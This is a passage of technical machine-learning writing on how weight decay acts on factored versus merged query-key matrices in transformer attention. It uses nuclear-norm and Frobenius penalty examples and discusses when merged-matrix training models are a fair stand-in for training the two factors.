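The sum of the singular values on the right is the nuclear norm of $W$. No pair of factors can give a smaller value, because $W$ is the sum of $q_r k_r^\top$ over the matching rows $q_r$ and $k_r$ of the two factors, and the nuclear norm of a sum is at most the sum of the nuclear norms. The nuclear norm of $W$ is therefore at most $\sum_r \lVert q_r\rVert\,\lVert k_r\rVert$, which is at most $\tfrac12\sum_r(\lVert q_r\rVert^2 + \lVert k_r\rVert^2)$. The balanced factors from the SVD reach the minimum.

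For the small head, half the sum of squared norms is 4 with the original factors and 300.01 after rescaling by $\text{diag}(10, 0.1)$. The minimum is $2 + \sqrt2 \approx 3.41$.

Applying weight decay to a merged matrix gives the penalty $\tfrac{\lambda}{2}\lVert W\rVert_F^2$ instead, which is $\tfrac{\lambda}{2}$ times the sum of the *squared* singular values. Li and colleagues include this penalty in their general model, and *Solvable dynamical model of in-context learning* (2026) also combines a merged matrix with weight decay.

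Unlike the Frobenius penalty, the nuclear norm penalty favours low rank. Suppose $\lambda = 1.5$ and the unpenalised loss is half the squared distance from $W$ to the small head's QK product, whose nonzero singular values are 2 and 1.41. The nuclear norm penalty subtracts 1.5 from each singular value, down to a minimum of zero, which gives 0.5 and 0 and reduces the rank to 1. The Frobenius penalty divides both values by 2.5, which gives 0.8 and 0.57 and leaves the rank at 2.

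The choice of penalty can also change how a head treats pairs of tokens that never occurred together in training. Take two destinations and two sources represented by perpendicular unit vectors, so that the entries of $W$ are their scores, and a start marker whose score is always 0. Training requires three of the four pairs to beat the start marker by a margin of at least 1, and the fourth pair never occurs. The smallest matrices that meet the requirement are

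$$
\text{Frobenius: } \begin{bmatrix} 1 & 1 \\ 1 & 0 \end{bmatrix}, \qquad
\text{nuclear: } \begin{bmatrix} 1 & 1 \\ 1 & 1 \end{bmatrix}.
$$

The first has rank 2 and leaves the unseen pair at 0. The second has rank 1 and gives the unseen pair the same score as the others. Margins matter because a logistic loss keeps falling as the scores grow. With very weak weight decay, the best matrix is therefore large and points in nearly the same direction as the smallest matrix that meets the margins. This does not show that ordinary training reaches the best matrix.

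The same caution applies to real models. They usually train with AdamW, which shrinks the weights in a separate step instead of adding a penalty to the loss, so the nuclear norm only approximates the effect of weight decay. Low rank can also arise without weight decay, as in Zhang and colleagues' separate model when training stops early.

### When a merged training model is a fair stand-in

Merging is reasonable when the question is which solution is best, provided that $d_\text{head}$ is large enough to represent that solution and the data determine it, or when a theorem is about the merged model itself. *Training Dynamics of Softmax Self-Attention* (Goel, Soltanolkotabi and Bartlett, 2026) trains merged matrices and cites the contrast that Zhang and colleagues found. Its convergence theorem covers a new optimiser that already rescales the gradients, so the result does not depend on merged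 training behaving like ordinary training.

The factors need to stay in any analysis of what a model learns first, how long training stalls, how sharply the model attends or how weight decay affects it. If the factors are close to balanced, the rule for $dW/dt$ above describes a single matrix while keeping the effect of training two. The rule applies only to standard attention, because with RoPE or query-key normalisation no single $W$ has a gradient that describes training.

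The weights of a finished model can still be merged, because the product gives the same scores as the two factors, however training produced them. A product computed from a checkpoint already reflects the rank limit, the weight decay and the order in which the model learned. The separate factors are needed again only if training resumes.
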